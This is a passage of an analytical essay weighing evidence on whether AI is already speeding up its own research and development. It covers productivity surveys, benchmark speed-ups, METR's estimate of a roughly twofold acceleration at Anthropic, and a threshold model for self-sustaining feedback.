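In this example, the growth rate has stopped rising by the time AI reaches 16 times its starting level, but almost all of the improvement is still to come. The end of the acceleration therefore wouldn't mean that the danger had passed.

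Ord considers this sequence plausible, but it depends on each round bringing the same percentage gain until AI is near the ceiling. If the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's research ability, the fast exponential phase would be shorter or might not happen at all, as in the median run of Forethought's model. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it, so that governments would know whether the rounds were still getting shorter.

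## Is AI already speeding up its own improvement?

In Ord's sequence, the growth rate starts to rise once AI takes over the research. Whether this has begun depends on what you measure. AI could do most of the work without making research much faster if the tasks it takes over were already quick, or if people have to spend extra time checking its work. Even if research does speed up, AI's abilities might not improve faster, because the next ideas may be harder to find.

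### How much of the work does AI do?

At Anthropic, AI was writing over 80% of approved code by May 2026 and doing 26% of research work with little supervision by August. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June, adds that the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On the most open-ended programming problems, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions, up from 26% six months earlier. (Another copy of Claude judged what counted as success.)

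According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The growth is real, but we can infer little from it about how large the share is now.

The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much faster engineers work. If an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code and AI did all of it instantly, the engineer would finish the same work in 60% of the time, which is about 1.7 times as fast. If checking the AI's code took up half of the time saved, the engineer would be only 1.25 times as fast.

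AI also makes code so easy to write that people produce more of it, including code of little value. For this reason, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed that AI could write 90% of a company's code and still make its engineers less than twice as productive. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would have done without AI, so the company gained only the value of the fixes, which may be much less than the value of four years of labor.

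Checking code could also slow people down. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, so an automated reviewer now checks every change. In a test on old code, this reviewer caught about a third of the bugs that had caused past failures of Anthropic's website.

### How good is AI at research?

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI as much as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. This is a large improvement, but on a task with a fixed goal and an easy way to measure success. It also depends on the starting code being slow, since nobody could make well-written code 52 times as fast.

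Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in compute. However, the agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, the agents' result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

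Choosing what to do next is closer to research taste. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's choice was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, about five months later, beat the researcher 64% of the time. Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, so 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgment than the researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative, because both models faced the same moments.

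Models do worse on other tests. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which six models attempted real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked models on its capabilities index.

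A perfect score on all of these tests would not show whether AI was getting better at improving AI. *What Improves, Who Drives It* separates an agent from its "improver", the process that proposes, tests and selects changes to the agent. If a company uses the same improver every time, it can produce a series of better agents without getting better at producing them. To test for recursive improvement, researchers would have to let the improver change too, and see whether each new version of the improver produced larger gains for the same effort.

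### How much faster do people work with AI?

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

In a wider survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported a median speed-up of 3 times but a rise of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. The two differ because people use some of the time they save on less valuable tasks. Respondents estimated the rise in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

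Surveys like these are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticized an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in a risk report, for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Experiments would be better evidence. In one influential 2025 experiment, AI made engineers less productive. But when METR (2026) ran a newer one, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those developers were the ones AI helped most, the experiment would underestimate its effect. METR also had trouble measuring how long a task took when a developer ran several AI agents at once. It concluded that the results were unreliable, but that AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before.

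### Are AI's abilities rising faster?

Between August and October 2026, METR looked at the rate of improvement of Anthropic's models rather than at productivity. Its staff spent eleven weeks at the company interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

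The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives METR's estimates, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
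| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, or the index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is only a correction of that error.

The estimate also depends on when you think the acceleration began. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* discusses figures that Anthropic released with Mythos Preview. If the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate is so high because Mythos Preview gained about 8 points in two months.

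One large jump doesn't establish a faster trend, because a company could get it by building an unusually large model and then return to its old pace. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change. He argues that Anthropic's later internal models rule out the single-jump explanation, since adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. His argument is good, but only people with access to those models can check it.

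### Could something else explain the acceleration?

AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew about 90% faster after April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. At the time, AI was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code. The likely cause was reasoning models and more use of reinforcement learning.

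In a later analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. The best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch could not settle on one growth rate.

This shows that a new method can nearly double the pace by itself. But it doesn't explain all of METR's finding. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, and most of the progress in that period came after the earlier acceleration, so the doubling since October 2025 is a further acceleration.

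Recent growth in the time horizon is harder to interpret. Anthropic says that the time horizon now doubles every four months, down from seven. Its examples are Claude models that could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that. Growth across these three models was fast but did not accelerate, since the time horizon doubled about every 2.7 months in the first year and every 4 months in the second. The best models are also becoming too capable for the test to measure precisely. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks can measure.

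Some of the growth may come from rapidly increasing the compute for reinforcement learning, which can't go on for long once reinforcement learning uses a large share of a company's chips. *METR Time Horizons* considers what would happen if this boost ended. After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, AI time horizons would be about ten times as long as they would have been at the old pace. Progress would then slow down, but AI would keep the gain.

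*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this guess, so outsiders can't tell how METR separated the effect of AI from the effect of more experiments or more staff, which a richer company can afford.

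Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Combined revenue can grow faster each year even if no company's growth rate rises. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grows faster as Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. For example, if one company starts with 90 units of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

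### What a doubling would require

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.)

Better software and more training compute both make AI more capable. If each normally contributes half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the acceleration is uncertain.

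Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, and each can partly replace the other, then without more compute, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double the pace of software research and nine times as fast to triple it.

Rising difficulty pushes the figure higher still. At the faster pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. The speed-up from AI therefore has to keep growing to sustain the doubled pace of progress, and Cotra estimates that it is now around tenfold. This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report, but those reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

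Other estimates of the productivity gain needed to double overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about 5-fold, and suggests that the AI Futures model implies about 8-fold. Anthropic had said it would take roughly ten times the gain it observed, or about 40-fold, which the Redwood post finds implausibly high. On all of these estimates, the fourfold gain that Anthropic staff reported in March would not have been enough for AI to double progress by itself.

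### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself, with no growth in staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research effort × effect of efficiency on AI ability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, as in the simple estimates of r. They assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1. To estimate how efficiency affects ability, they use the relationship between models' training compute and their scores on the Epoch index. Each doubling of compute goes with about 4.5 more points (a slope of 6.5 per unit of natural log), and they assume that doubling efficiency raises scores by the same amount.

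That leaves the effect of AI ability on research, which has to be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index has to raise research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research that much more productive.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff now report a fourfold gain. Over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

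At 9% per point, doubling efficiency raises research effort by just under 50%, less than the 100% needed for the process to sustain itself.

Both numbers are fragile. The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Threshold per point | Estimate per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year, as one estimate for the whole development process suggests | 7% | 9% |
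| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues find at small scale | 42% | 9% |
| Research effort grows 9-fold a year | 31% | 9% |
| AI has doubled productivity instead of quadrupling it | 15% | 4% |
| AI has quadrupled the output of labor, which is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

The condition for self-sustaining acceleration already holds in one row, but in the others it is further from being met than it appears from the published figures. The calculation also combines results from two different models, since the fourfold gain is for Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

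The 9% is an average over more than a year, so the effect per point could have risen during that time. If the first 8 points made research 1.5 times as productive and the last 8 produced the rest of the gain, the effect would have been 5% per point at first and 13% more recently. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

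They also describe a way to estimate the effect without asking people how productive they feel. Older research suggests that one more point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the AI. Multiplying that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems gives the effect on total research effort. To reach the 15% threshold, the share would have to be about half if the 30% estimate is right, and practically all if the 15% estimate is right. No company publishes this share. The 100-fold growth at OpenAI suggests that it is rising fast, but it could still be well below half.

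In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Faster progress below the threshold

A doubling of the pace at Anthropic and an estimate below the threshold could both be right. Multiplying 9% by 6.5 gives a feedback strength of about 0.6. Suppose growth in staff and chips alone would raise efficiency by 10%. The better AI then adds 6%, which leads to another 3.6%, and so on. The total approaches 25%, so in the long run progress is 2.5 times as fast as without the feedback.

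This kind of speed-up depends on staff and chips continuing to grow. Without that growth, each round of gains would be smaller than the last and progress would slow. Above the threshold, progress would keep accelerating even if staff and chips stayed fixed. METR's assessment doesn't show which case applies, because Anthropic's staff and chips were growing throughout.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration, which Cotra says the company crosses when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI had made its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher.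 METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

### Two readings of the evidence

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software intelligence explosion and that the existing evidence is consistent with it. They think that the gains from automation have not reached the threshold for such an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They extrapolate recent trends and tentatively expect AI to be able to do months-long research projects by mid-2028.

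Based on limited data, they think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion. They also consider two other obstacles, and find the evidence on compute mixed and the evidence on hard-to-automate tasks indirect. They cite Cunningham and colleagues for their claim that AI is approaching the threshold, so that claim depends on the same 15% and 9% and is not an independent estimate.

A skeptic could accept nearly all of the measurements and still doubt that an explosion is coming. The fastest gains are on tasks with clear goals, and Cunningham and colleagues say that AI working independently on algorithms has often hit diminishing returns quickly. Better filtering of training data may help only once. The pace nearly doubled in 2024 because of a new method, and the current acceleration could be another burst that ends once AI has made the easy improvements. The 17-month path to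 a tenfold speed-up also assumes full automation, but AI still completes only about a quarter of Anthropic's research work with little supervision.

But people who expected little acceleration have been wrong so far. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) gave 8%. According to Mowshowitz, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is well above that, though METR considers a figure as low as 1.3 possible.

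The two readings differ most on what would happen if the outside inputs stopped growing. On the skeptical reading, progress would soon slow, while above the threshold it would keep accelerating. Nobody has been able to observe which would happen, because companies keep adding chips and staff. That growth may slow, since local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.
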